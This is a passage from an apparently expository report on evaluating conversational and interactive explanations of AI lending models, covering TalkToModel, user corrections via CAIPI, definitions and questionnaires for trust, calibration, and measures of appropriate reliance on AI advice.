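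Answering questions also reveals how the model works. The answer "$40,000 or less" reveals an exact threshold in the tree, and someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct the whole tree. If approval depends on a single threshold between zero and $92,000, even "what if" questions alone can locate it to within $720 in seven well-chosen attempts. This information does no harm if applicants use it to borrow less, but it does if they use it to lie about the purpose of the loan. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions or replacing exact thresholds with phrases like "slightly older", though both measures also make the system less useful to honest applicants.

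### From a sentence to a computed answer

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, present a system that supports longer conversations about any classifier for data in tables. Suppose the loan officer types, "What if this applicant asked for $40,000?" TalkToModel would handle the question in four steps:

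1. A small language model translates the sentence into a command in a simple programming language. Here the command is to select this applicant, set the loan size to $40,000 and compute the probability of default.
2. While the language model writes the command, the software blocks any text that would break the rules of the programming language. The rules include the dataset's column names, so the command can't refer to a feature that doesn't exist.
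3. The software runs the command on the lending model.
4. It inserts the result into a prewritten sentence that also states the conditions, such as the new loan size.

If the officer then types, "And what if they owned a home?", a special command retrieves the earlier settings.

When a user asks why the model made a prediction, TalkToModel runs Kernel SHAP and four versions of LIME. For each explanation, it slightly changes the features with the largest attributions and measures how far the prediction moves. It presents the explanation whose top features move the prediction most, and uses stability to break near-ties. If a lender used this system, two similar applicants could get explanations from different methods, so the reasons it gives them would not be comparable.

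The language model doesn't write the answers, so it can't invent a number, but it can translate a question into the wrong command. Slack and colleagues tested this step on questions that crowd workers had reworded. On the German credit data, the best language model produced exactly the right command 63.5% of the time. The rate was 74.6% when the command had a familiar structure and 44.6% when it didn't. A wrong command can return a correct answer to a different question. The prewritten sentences repeat the conditions, which helps users notice when this happens. An officer who asked about $40,000 and reads "for a loan of $4,000" can see the mistake.

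In the user study, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with training in machine learning answered questions about a diabetes model, half with TalkToModel and half with a popular dashboard. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. If unanswered questions count as wrong, they scored about 79% with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across all participants, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

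TalkToModel did much worse in a later study. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced its conversational parts with one general-purpose language model that chooses from 11 functions, such as "explain why not" and "what if", and writes the reply. It kept the same diabetes model and explainers. Thirty lay participants used both versions and answered 59.0% of questions correctly with the original and 92.1% with the new one. The study deliberately included some questions that required several turns of conversation, and the original often lost track of what words like "it" referred to.

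Both studies show that a good conversation helps people find information that the system can compute. Neither tested whether people make better decisions with that information.

### Correcting the model

Suppose the officer learns from such a conversation that renting raised the venture applicant's risk. The officer thinks this is a bad reason because even wealthy people rent in this city.

Sokol and Flach describe explanatory debugging, a method Kulesza and colleagues developed that lets people correct an email sorter. For each message, the sorter shows which words count for and against a category. Users who disagree can change a word's weight, which changes the model.

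A lender could do the same with a scorecard that adds up points for each feature. Suppose renting adds 12 percentage points of risk and the officer reduces this to 4. The venture applicant's risk falls from 94% to 86%, which is still above the 36% cut-off, so the lender still refuses the loan. But every other renter's risk also falls by 8 points, so the lender now approves renters who previously scored between 36% and 44%, even though the officer has never seen their files.

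Most models don't have one weight per feature that a user could edit. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) therefore introduces CAIPI, a method that corrects a model by adding training examples. CAIPI repeatedly picks a case, usually one with an uncertain prediction, and shows the user the prediction and a LIME explanation. If both are right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right answer. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the user marks the features that should not have counted. CAIPI then adds copies of the case to the training data, with the same outcome but different values for the marked features, and retrains the model so that it learns that the outcome does not depend on those features.

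The user has to know the right outcome. Nobody knows whether the venture applicant would have defaulted, so the officer would need a similar past loan that ended in default. The officer would then mark renting as a wrong reason, and CAIPI would add copies of that loan in which the borrower sometimes rents and sometimes owns a home.

Teso and Kersting report that CAIPI improved both predictions and explanations in experiments on text and images. In lending, however, the copies could harm other applicants. Suppose the training data contains similar loans to 100 renters, 60 of whom defaulted, and 100 homeowners, 40 of whom defaulted. A model that uses only home ownership would predict a default risk of 60% for renters and 40% for homeowners. Now suppose CAIPI adds 100 copies of the officer's case, half of them renters and half homeowners, all labelled as defaults. The gap between the groups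 narrows, but both risks rise. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender would now refuse the homeowners as well as the renters.

| Correction | Risk for renters | Risk for homeowners | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 100 copies, all defaults | 73% | 60% | 13 |
| 100 copies, half defaults and half repaid | 57% | 43% | 13 |
| Penalty on the wrong reason, λ = 0.25 | 55% | 45% | 10 |

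The third row shows a remedy. If the officer also corrects a case in which the borrower repaid the loan, the copies balance out and the average risk stays at 50%.

The last row uses another method, which Teso and Kersting mention as possibly more effective. The developer adds a penalty to the training objective for relying on the marked features:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_{j\in C}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

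Here C is the set of features that the user marked as wrong reasons, and the term in brackets is the gradient for feature j. Training averages both parts over the examples. λ controls how heavily training penalizes the model for using a marked feature. In the example, which uses a linear model and squared error, a λ of 0.25 halves the gap. The penalty requires a model with a useful gradient, so it wouldn't work on decision trees, whereas CAIPI's copies work with any model.

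All these methods assume that the user is right. In the invented data, renters do default more often, so a model that uses home ownership classifies 60% of these loans correctly at a cut-off of 50%, while a model that ignores it classifies only 50% correctly. The officer's knowledge of the city may justify the correction if the old data came from somewhere else, but a hunch does not. The lender may also decide to accept lower accuracy for the sake of fairness.

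The explainer can also mislead the officer. LIME and SHAP gave different explanations in the lending study, so a user who corrects a LIME explanation may be correcting a fault that the model doesn't have. It is safer to first change renting to owning in a few applications and check whether the score changes. After the correction, the developer should check whether the model now relies on a related feature, such as the postcode, in place of home ownership.

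A 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, cited in *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022), found that giving feedback can lower people's trust in a model and their estimate of its accuracy, even when the feedback makes the model more accurate. People who spend time looking for mistakes naturally remember them. CAIPI could strengthen this effect because it chooses cases that the model is unsure about.

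Applicants should be able to correct their own data and send an objection to someone who can overrule the score, which is what the Glass-Box visitors wanted. They should not be able to correct the lender's model, because each of them has a stake in the result.

### More trust, and more mistakes

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), a small study of loan decisions, seems to show that interactivity increases trust. Participants used two AI models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Their average trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with feature importance, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation and 4.22 when they could ask questions.

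The study had 15 participants, about four in each of four conditions, and Sunny calls the results exploratory. The paper gives the number of loan applications per participant as five in one place and 15 in another. More importantly, higher trust is good only if the model is trustworthy. Sunny notes that participants accepted even the less accurate model more readily when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it.

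He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, also measured what people did. They asked 306 participants to judge ten loan applications each. Participants decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. One group saw only the advice, and another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation through a conversational interface. One interface used buttons and menus, one also steered participants towards the features they had relied on in their first decision, and one ran on GPT-4 and let them type anything.

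| Interface | Session length in minutes | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's advice when it was right | Kept their own decision when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Conversation with buttons | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Steered conversation | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

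The last two columns cover only cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI. With explanations, people tended to follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. The benefit of following correct advice and the harm of following wrong advice largely cancelled out, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The AI's advice was right 70% of the time, so every group would have done better by always following it.

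The GPT-4 conversation took the longest and had the worst result in the last column. Participants who had decided correctly on their own followed wrong advice 89% of the time. The GPT-4 group was also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which features were important to the AI's advice. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which a fluent conversation makes people think they understand more than they do. They added this group after registering their plans for the study, so the result needs confirmation.

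Trust ratings would have shown little of this. Participants in three of the four groups with explanations rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than participants who saw only the advice did, but ratings of reliability and trust did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with conversation than with the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant.

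*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that earlier research found conversation can help people rely on AI more appropriately than fixed explanations do, but can also make them follow the AI when it is wrong. A lender therefore can't assume that a conversational system will improve its officers' decisions.

### Questions that only confirm

People can use an interactive system to confirm a mistaken belief. For *Explanation Navigator*, researchers interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning. The interviews concerned an application for a higher credit limit, and each participant saw an attribution chart, a counterfactual and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied. All nine used the curves to rank the features, although a steep curve doesn't show that a feature contributed much to the current score.

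The researchers then showed all three explanations side by side so that participants could find the right answers. One participant who had ranked the features from the curves saw a similar ranking in the attribution chart and concluded that the curves had been a good source. Others ignored any chart that didn't fit what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart didn't reliably correct the misreadings either, because it never told participants that their earlier conclusions were unsupported.

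The researchers then built a chatbot that explains why the current chart doesn't contain the answer to the question, then shows one that does. They tested it online with 316 people. Those with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

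For attribution charts, the average score was 49.3% with the chart alone, 61.5% with a chatbot that only explained the chart's limits, and 76.0% with the full version. Scores on the four answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4%, so participants had learned more than to be cautious and answer "cannot tell", which would have scored 60% if given every time. The online study had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that conversation alone fails to correct misreadings comes from the nine interviews.

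Some people may not ask questions at all. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations and sources made users of language models less willing to ask follow-up questions. An officer who immediately gets a fluent explanation may feel there is nothing left to ask. A lender should therefore put essential information, such as the limits of the explanation, in the first answer.

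### Invented answers

TalkToModel's prewritten sentences prevent invented answers, but newer systems let a language model write the reply. Nguyen and colleagues found that 92% to 94% of such replies matched the explainer's output. If 93% of replies are accurate and errors are independent, a conversation with ten replies has a 52% chance of containing at least one error.

A reply can also match the explainer's output and still be wrong about the model, because the explainer may be wrong. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* with models that play a survival game. A language model used SHAP and other tools to explain a player's choices. Another language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the player would do in altered situations, and the researchers ran the player to check them. The explanations scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1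 for fluency, but fewer than 20% of the predictions were right.

Kim and colleagues then added a checking step. The system splits its draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the situation and running the player again. It removes or rewrites claims that fail, and leaves out or hedges those it can't settle. This raised the share of correct predictions to 46%. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running any tests left the share at 18%.

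A lender can check the reasons in a draft reply the same way as those in a refusal letter, by changing the named features and rerunning the lending model.

Kim and colleagues also warn that familiar data can hide the problem. A language model has learned that heavy debt generally makes default more likely, so it can often predict a credit model's output without any insight into that model. A tester should therefore include a lending model with an unusual rule, such as treating a high income as a risk, and check whether the replies reveal that rule.

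### Testing an interactive explanation

Before spending money on language software, a lender can run what Sokol and Flach call a Wizard of Oz study. A hidden person plays the chatbot, using only the functions the finished system would have. The study shows which questions applicants and officers ask and whether the answers help them.

The questions collected this way can serve as test cases. Nguyen and colleagues test whether the system chooses the right function, gives a reply that matches the function's output, and uses the earlier conversation correctly. The lender should add reworded questions, questions that the system can't answer, and questions based on a false assumption, such as "Why did my age count against me?" when it didn't. It should also compare the claims in the replies with the lending model, because Nguyen and colleagues' tests don't check the explainer.

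Long conversations need a separate test. The tester can ask the same questions in a different order and check that the answers agree. For example, an applicant should not get a different reason for a refusal because they asked about income first.

Tests with people need a comparison group that gets a good fixed explanation, because any benefit might otherwise come from the information rather than the conversation. Testers should check what people have learned with the chatbot switched off and offer "cannot tell" as an answer, as in the *Explanation Navigator* study. The past cases used to test officers' decisions should include enough that the model got wrong. Conversation records will show whether officers ever asked a question that could have changed their minds, such as what would have led the model to the opposite decision.

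Conversations also take time. In He and colleagues' study, a session of ten applications took 30 minutes longer using the conversation with buttons than with advice alone. At that rate, an officer who handles 20 applications a day would need an extra hour. The lender could reserve conversations for borderline cases and applicants who object.

If users can correct the model, the lender can test the correction process by planting a fault. It could train a copy of the model on data in which a meaningless column, such as the last digit of the application number, predicts default. Officers who don't know about the fault then try to find and correct it. The lender can measure how many succeed, how long they take, and whether the corrected model predicts default better than the faulty copy on new data in which the column doesn't predict default.

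Before any real correction takes effect, the lender should rerun the model on a large set of past applications and list every decision that would change. Someone other than the officer who made the correction should review the list, and the lender should keep the old model so it can undo the change. In the venture applicant's case, this list would have shown straight away that the officer's correction affected other renters and left the refusal in place.

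## Defining and measuring trust

Developers often justify explanations by claiming they increase people's trust in a model, so evaluators need to know what trust is and when it is appropriate. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) found that researchers had not agreed on a definition of appropriate trust and often confused it with appropriate reliance.

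### From belief to behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most common definition of trust, which is the attitude that a person or machine will help one achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. A loan officer who uses a risk score, for example, has something to lose because a wrong score can lead to a bad loan.

Lee and See use a model from psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a loan officer who has seen a credit score predict several defaults correctly believes it is accurate (belief), feels confident in it (trust, an attitude), plans to follow it on the next application (intention), and refuses the loan when the score predicts a default (reliance, a behaviour).

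Trust and reliance can diverge. An officer may trust the score but have no time to look at it, or may trust their own judgement more. An overworked officer may also follow a score without trusting it. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites recent meta-analyses that cast doubt on how closely stated trust and reliance are related. In He and colleagues' loan study, explanations affected reliance without significantly changing trust ratings.

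According to Lee and See, people base their trust on a system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). An explanation mostly provides information about process. Trust with several bases tends to be more stable than trust with only one. A user who knows only the model's track record may stop trusting it after a few bad errors, whereas one who also understands how it works can judge whether those errors are likely to recur.

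### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. An officer who believes a model is right 90% of the time, when it is right only 75%, overtrusts it by 15 percentage points.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a lender's model is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, and the lender receives equal numbers of each. Two loan officers estimate the model's accuracy.

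| | Salaried | Self-employed | Average | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's actual accuracy | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 35 points |
| First officer's estimate | 80% | 78% | 79% | 2 points |
| Second officer's estimate | 80% | 45% | 62.5% | 35 points |

The first officer's average trust is almost exactly right, but its resolution is poor. The second officer undertrusts the model by 15 points but has perfect resolution. Suppose each officer would be right 70% of the time without the model, knows this, and follows the model only where it seems more accurate than they are. The first officer follows it for all applicants and is right 77.5% of the time. The second follows it only for salaried applicants and is right 82.5% of the time, so a tester who looked only at average trust would prefer the less accurate officer.

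Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. An officer with high functional specificity can lose trust in a faulty explainer and still trust the score. An officer with high temporal specificity trusts the score less during a recession, when old repayment records are a worse guide.

A general inclination to trust machines is not necessarily a problem. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Some of the studies they review also suggest that more trusting people are better at judging whom to trust.

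### What makes trust warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that trust in AI requires risk. The user has to believe that a bad outcome is possible and want to avoid it. An experiment that asks volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore doesn't measure trust.

Trust also needs a contract, a specific thing the user trusts the model to do. A loan officer might trust a model to predict defaults but not to treat men and women equally. These are two contracts, and each needs its own evidence.

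Even the contract "the model is correct" involves more than overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better than chance, and an explanation that reveals where it tends to be right. For example, it might be right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones. An officer who knows this can follow the model for the first group and do the opposite for the second. The explanation improves the officer's resolution without changing the model's accuracy.

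Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, Jacovi and colleagues ask whether the trust would change if someone changed the model's ability to keep the contract. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Well-funded projects often have both a good interface and a good model, so this user may be right to expect good predictions. But the user would still trust a bad model with the same interface, so the trust is unwarranted.

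Warranted trust therefore requires more than good calibration. A loan officer who assumes that every credit model is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated for a model with that accuracy, but only by luck.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. One is the model's reasoning, which produces intrinsic trust when the user understands how the model really works and finds that it matches their idea of good reasoning. An unfaithful explanation can't produce intrinsic trust because it doesn't show the real reasoning. Even a simple decision tree for credit decisions can't produce it in a user who has no idea what good reasoning about credit looks like.

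Extrinsic trust comes from the model's record, such as test results, performance in use or an expert's assessment. It is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. Lenders, for example, see repayments only for the loans they approved, so their records don't show how many refused applicants would have repaid.

### An experiment that separates the model from the explanation

Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, then making the model better or worse and measuring trust again. The more trust changes in response, the more of it is warranted. The tester can vary the model and the explanation separately to find out what the explanation contributes.

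Suppose participants estimate how many of the next 100 scores will be right. The table shows invented averages for a good model and a bad one.

| What participants see | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 65% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 76 | 73 | 3 |
| Advice with a revealing explanation | 87 | 68 | 19 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 87 | 84 | 3 |

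The revealing and persuasive explanations both raise trust in the good model by 11 points. The persuasive one raises trust in the bad model just as much, so only the revealing one helps people tell the models apart. A study that used only the good model would miss this difference.

The tester should assign participants to the groups at random, keep the applications and layout the same, and pay people according to their decisions, so that following wrong advice costs them money. If participants don't learn whether the borrowers repaid, they can't judge the model by its record. Any extra ability to tell the models apart must then come from the explanation. A second version of the experiment can reveal the outcomes to test extrinsic trust. The experiment could also include a group that gets placebo explanations, such as reasons taken from someone else's application, to see whether people respond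 to the content of an explanation or merely to its presence.

*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies and found only two that varied the faithfulness of the explanation. It also reports an experiment in which people trusted placebo explanations about as much as real ones.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment that combined three levels of model accuracy with three levels of explanation faithfulness. Accuracy affected trust the most. For the model with medium accuracy (76%), an unfaithful explanation lowered trust, while a faithful one did not. Explanations never raised trust, but they were minimal, and richer ones might have raised it.

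### What questionnaires measure

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. The most popular one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95. Many researchers therefore reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all 12 into one score.

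Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people. Each participant watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one of which worked well and the other badly. Trust scores clearly differed between the two conditions, averaging 4.57 for the chatbot when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it made absurd mistakes. A single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly. Separate scales for trust and distrust, which had a correlation of −0.70, fitted better but still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately and never combining them.

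A combined score can hide the difference between someone with little trust or distrust and someone with a lot of both. Suppose one officer has barely used the model and averages 2 on both the trust and the distrust statements. Another trusts it for salaried applicants but is suspicious of it for self-employed ones, and averages 5 on trust and 6.2 on distrust. Both have a combined score of 3.67. The first officer needs more experience with the model, but the second may already understand it well.

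The second scale may be partly an artefact of negative wording, because people sometimes misread negative statements or respond to them differently. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two dimensions but could not rule out this cause. They consider a single score acceptable because the answers to the 12 statements are closely related. Both approaches use the same answers, so a lender can report two scores without asking more questions.

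In McGrath and colleagues' studies, people read about AI systems that had performed well or badly, or had treated users fairly or unfairly. Trust scores were higher for the better systems and strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. The studies did not measure whether people actually followed the recommendations.

McGrath and colleagues also produced a short version with three statements, which say that the user is confident in the AI, finds it reliable and can trust it. It is quick enough to repeat during a long task. But all three statements are positive, so the short version can't distinguish distrust from a lack of trust.

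Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change a questionnaire's wording, and few check that the altered version still works. The word "system" can be ambiguous in a study of explanations, because it could mean the model, the explainer or both. Only three of the 17 publications with explanations reviewed in *Should We Trust (X)AI?* measured trust in the explanation itself. A lender, for example, should ask about trust in the score and trust in the explanation separately.

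*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) recommends a questionnaire that asks whether the system is predictable, reliable, efficient and believable, among other things. It assumes that people have used the system a lot, so it wouldn't suit an applicant who has read one letter. The paper argues that the questionnaire is reliable because most of its statements overlap with those in older, tested questionnaires. This is weak evidence, since a new selection of statements needs its own test.

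Newer questionnaires make finer distinctions. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) uses 27 pairs of opposite adjectives to separate cognitive trust, which concerns qualities like competence, from affective trust, which is more emotional. The two usually rise and fall together (correlation 0.78), but the distinction could still be useful for a conversational system, where a friendly tone might increase affective trust without making the model any better. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a questionnaire about a specific piece of advice rather than the whole system. A lender could use the same approach for individual loan applications, but would have to test any new wording.

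None of these questionnaires can show on its own whether trust is calibrated. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with a model's accuracy of 75%, because the two numbers measure different things. The lender can use a questionnaire to compare groups of officers. To check calibration, it should ask officers a question whose answer it can compare with the facts, such as "For how many of the next 100 self-employed applicants will the score be right?"

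### Telling people about a model's limits

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge a model better if they know its weaknesses. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI system that assesses photographs of skin for melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Each person rated 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the most influential pixels.

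Beforehand, participants received one of five introductions. One group saw no examples. Three others saw two example predictions, either both reliable, both unreliable, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that the system was unstable, meaning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction and its explanation.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the fifth group trusted the individual predictions about 6 points more than the group that saw no examples. Learning about a serious weakness therefore did not make people more sceptical overall. Scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between these two groups after controlling for participants' existing attitudes and knowledge.

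Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limits can affect calibration, depending on how researchers measure it, but their evidence is limited. The fifth group, which saw the warning, did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same kinds of examples without it. The extra trust may therefore have come from the examples or the fuller introduction rather than the disclosure.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is not surprising, because participants never learned the correct diagnoses and so could not tell which predictions were wrong.

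Ventura and colleagues also divided the cases into five sets and found that the set a person saw affected the calibration of their case-by-case trust much more than the introduction did, explaining 31% of the variation on average. They take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but the same result could arise if nobody did. Suppose everyone gives a rating of 70, and the model is right for 70% of one set and 90% of another. People who saw the first set would look perfectly calibrated, while the ratings from people who saw the second would look 20 points too low. Consistent with this, the set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

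The participants had little at stake, since they were not patients and could earn only a small bonus for estimating accuracy well. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, the study measured perceived accuracy more than trust. Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. The study gives lenders a reason to test any warning about a model's limits before relying on it to make loan officers more careful.

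### Whether anyone can trust a machine

One objection is that people can only rely on machines, not trust them. Jacovi and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Annette Baier, who used "reliance" for a person's attitude to an object such as a stool. We may feel betrayed when a friend lets us down, but not when a stool collapses, because we never thought the stool had any intentions towards us. A credit model has no intentions either, so by this argument an officer can't trust it.

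Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intentions to AI models, even though the models are tools. Lee and See describe research that supports this. For example, dominant people tended to like software that gave firm instructions, while submissive people preferred software that made tentative suggestions. But this shows only that people treat machines as if they had intentions. If trust requires good will and the model has none, their trust is based on a mistake.

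The trust a lender needs to test does not require the AI to have good will. Lee and See's definition requires only that a person expects help in a risky situation. Jacovi and colleagues test whether trust is warranted by checking whether the model can keep its contract, and they accept that an AI has no real intent.

Some questionnaire results also suggest that trust in AI differs from trust in people. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, a tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to trust in the AI systems, while a tendency to trust machines predicted it better. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), ratings of an AI's benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so participants barely distinguished between its good will and its principles.

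The objection still affects which questions to ask. Jian and colleagues' questionnaire includes statements that the system is "deceptive" and "underhanded", which make little sense for something without intentions. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* surveyed 923 people and measured distrust with only two statements, about whether AI can intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice. Someone could reject both statements and still think a credit model is useless. A lender should instead ask about the contract it cares about, such as whether the score is accurate or whether the model treats similar applicants alike.

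The lender's staff do have intentions, so an applicant can feel betrayed by them. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in an AI's developer as ordinary trust between people, which needs separate study. A survey of applicants should therefore cover trust in both the lender and the model, because an applicant may believe the score is accurate but doubt that the lender would listen to an objection.

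## Measuring whether people rely on AI advice when they should

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. A loan officer can become more accurate by learning to tell good advice from bad, or by following a fairly good model more often without thinking about it. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations, lists reliance among the criteria that an existing taxonomy omits or defines poorly.

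### Advice at once or after a first decision

In a concurrent design, the officer sees the application and the AI's advice together and makes one decision. This matches the job if the advice normally appears beside the application. But if the officer and the AI both refuse an applicant, the tester can't tell whether the advice affected the officer's decision.

In a sequential design, as in He and colleagues' loan study, the officer decides alone, then sees the advice and can change the decision. Researchers took this design from studies of how people use advice from other people. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the first decision is essential, because it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong without it.

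They also admit that deciding first changes the task. People who have already worked through a case are mentally prepared for the advice, so they may follow wrong advice less often, but they may also cling to their first answer. One alternative is to train a model on decisions that people made without advice and use it to estimate what each participant would have decided alone.

A lender could instead hide the advice for a random half of the test applications. Suppose that, on applications the AI gets wrong, officers are right 60% of the time without the advice and only 44% of the time with it. The advice has then lowered their accuracy on those applications by 16 percentage points, though nobody can tell which individual decisions it changed.

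### Eight outcomes and three ways to label them

A person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and identifies three views of how to classify these outcomes.

The table applies these views to an invented test in which an officer makes yes-or-no decisions on 100 past loans. The officer's first decision is right for 70 of them, and the AI's advice is right for 80.

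| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Loans | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
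| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

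The traditional view uses only the advice and the final decision, so it also works when people see the advice from the start. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, leaves out the four outcomes in which the person's first decision matches the advice, because those outcomes don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, concerns whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms them. Its labels are easy to misread. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that someone switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

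The views matter to different people. A wrongly refused applicant is harmed whether or not the officer would have made the same mistake alone, and the traditional view counts both cases. A lender deciding whether to keep the AI needs to know which mistakes its advice caused or prevented, which requires knowing what the officer decided before seeing the advice.

Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view, and two used the dominance view. Twenty had a sequential design and four had a concurrent one, so some used both. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

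### What each measure counts

The common measures can be calculated from the same 100 loans.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | Experiments in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final decisions, out of all decisions | 79 of 100 | 16 |
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the advice, out of all decisions | 85 of 100 | 8 |
| Switching | Changes to the AI's answer, out of first decisions that differed from it | 15 of 30 | 8 |
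| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first decisions that the person corrected, out of those where the AI was right | 12 of 20, or 0.6 | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first decisions that the person kept, out of those where the AI was wrong | 7 of 10, or 0.7 | 9 |

Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on the AI, but not whether they should. An officer who switched in 15 of the 30 disagreements could have done so in cases where the AI was right or in cases where it was wrong.

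Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two measures and recommend using them together. An officer who always switches to the AI's answer has a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, while one who never switches has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, so reporting only one measure can make a harmful change look like an improvement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

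"Over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are less precise terms, because researchers divide by different totals. Thirteen experiments in the review measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

| Divide by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 13 of 20 (65%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
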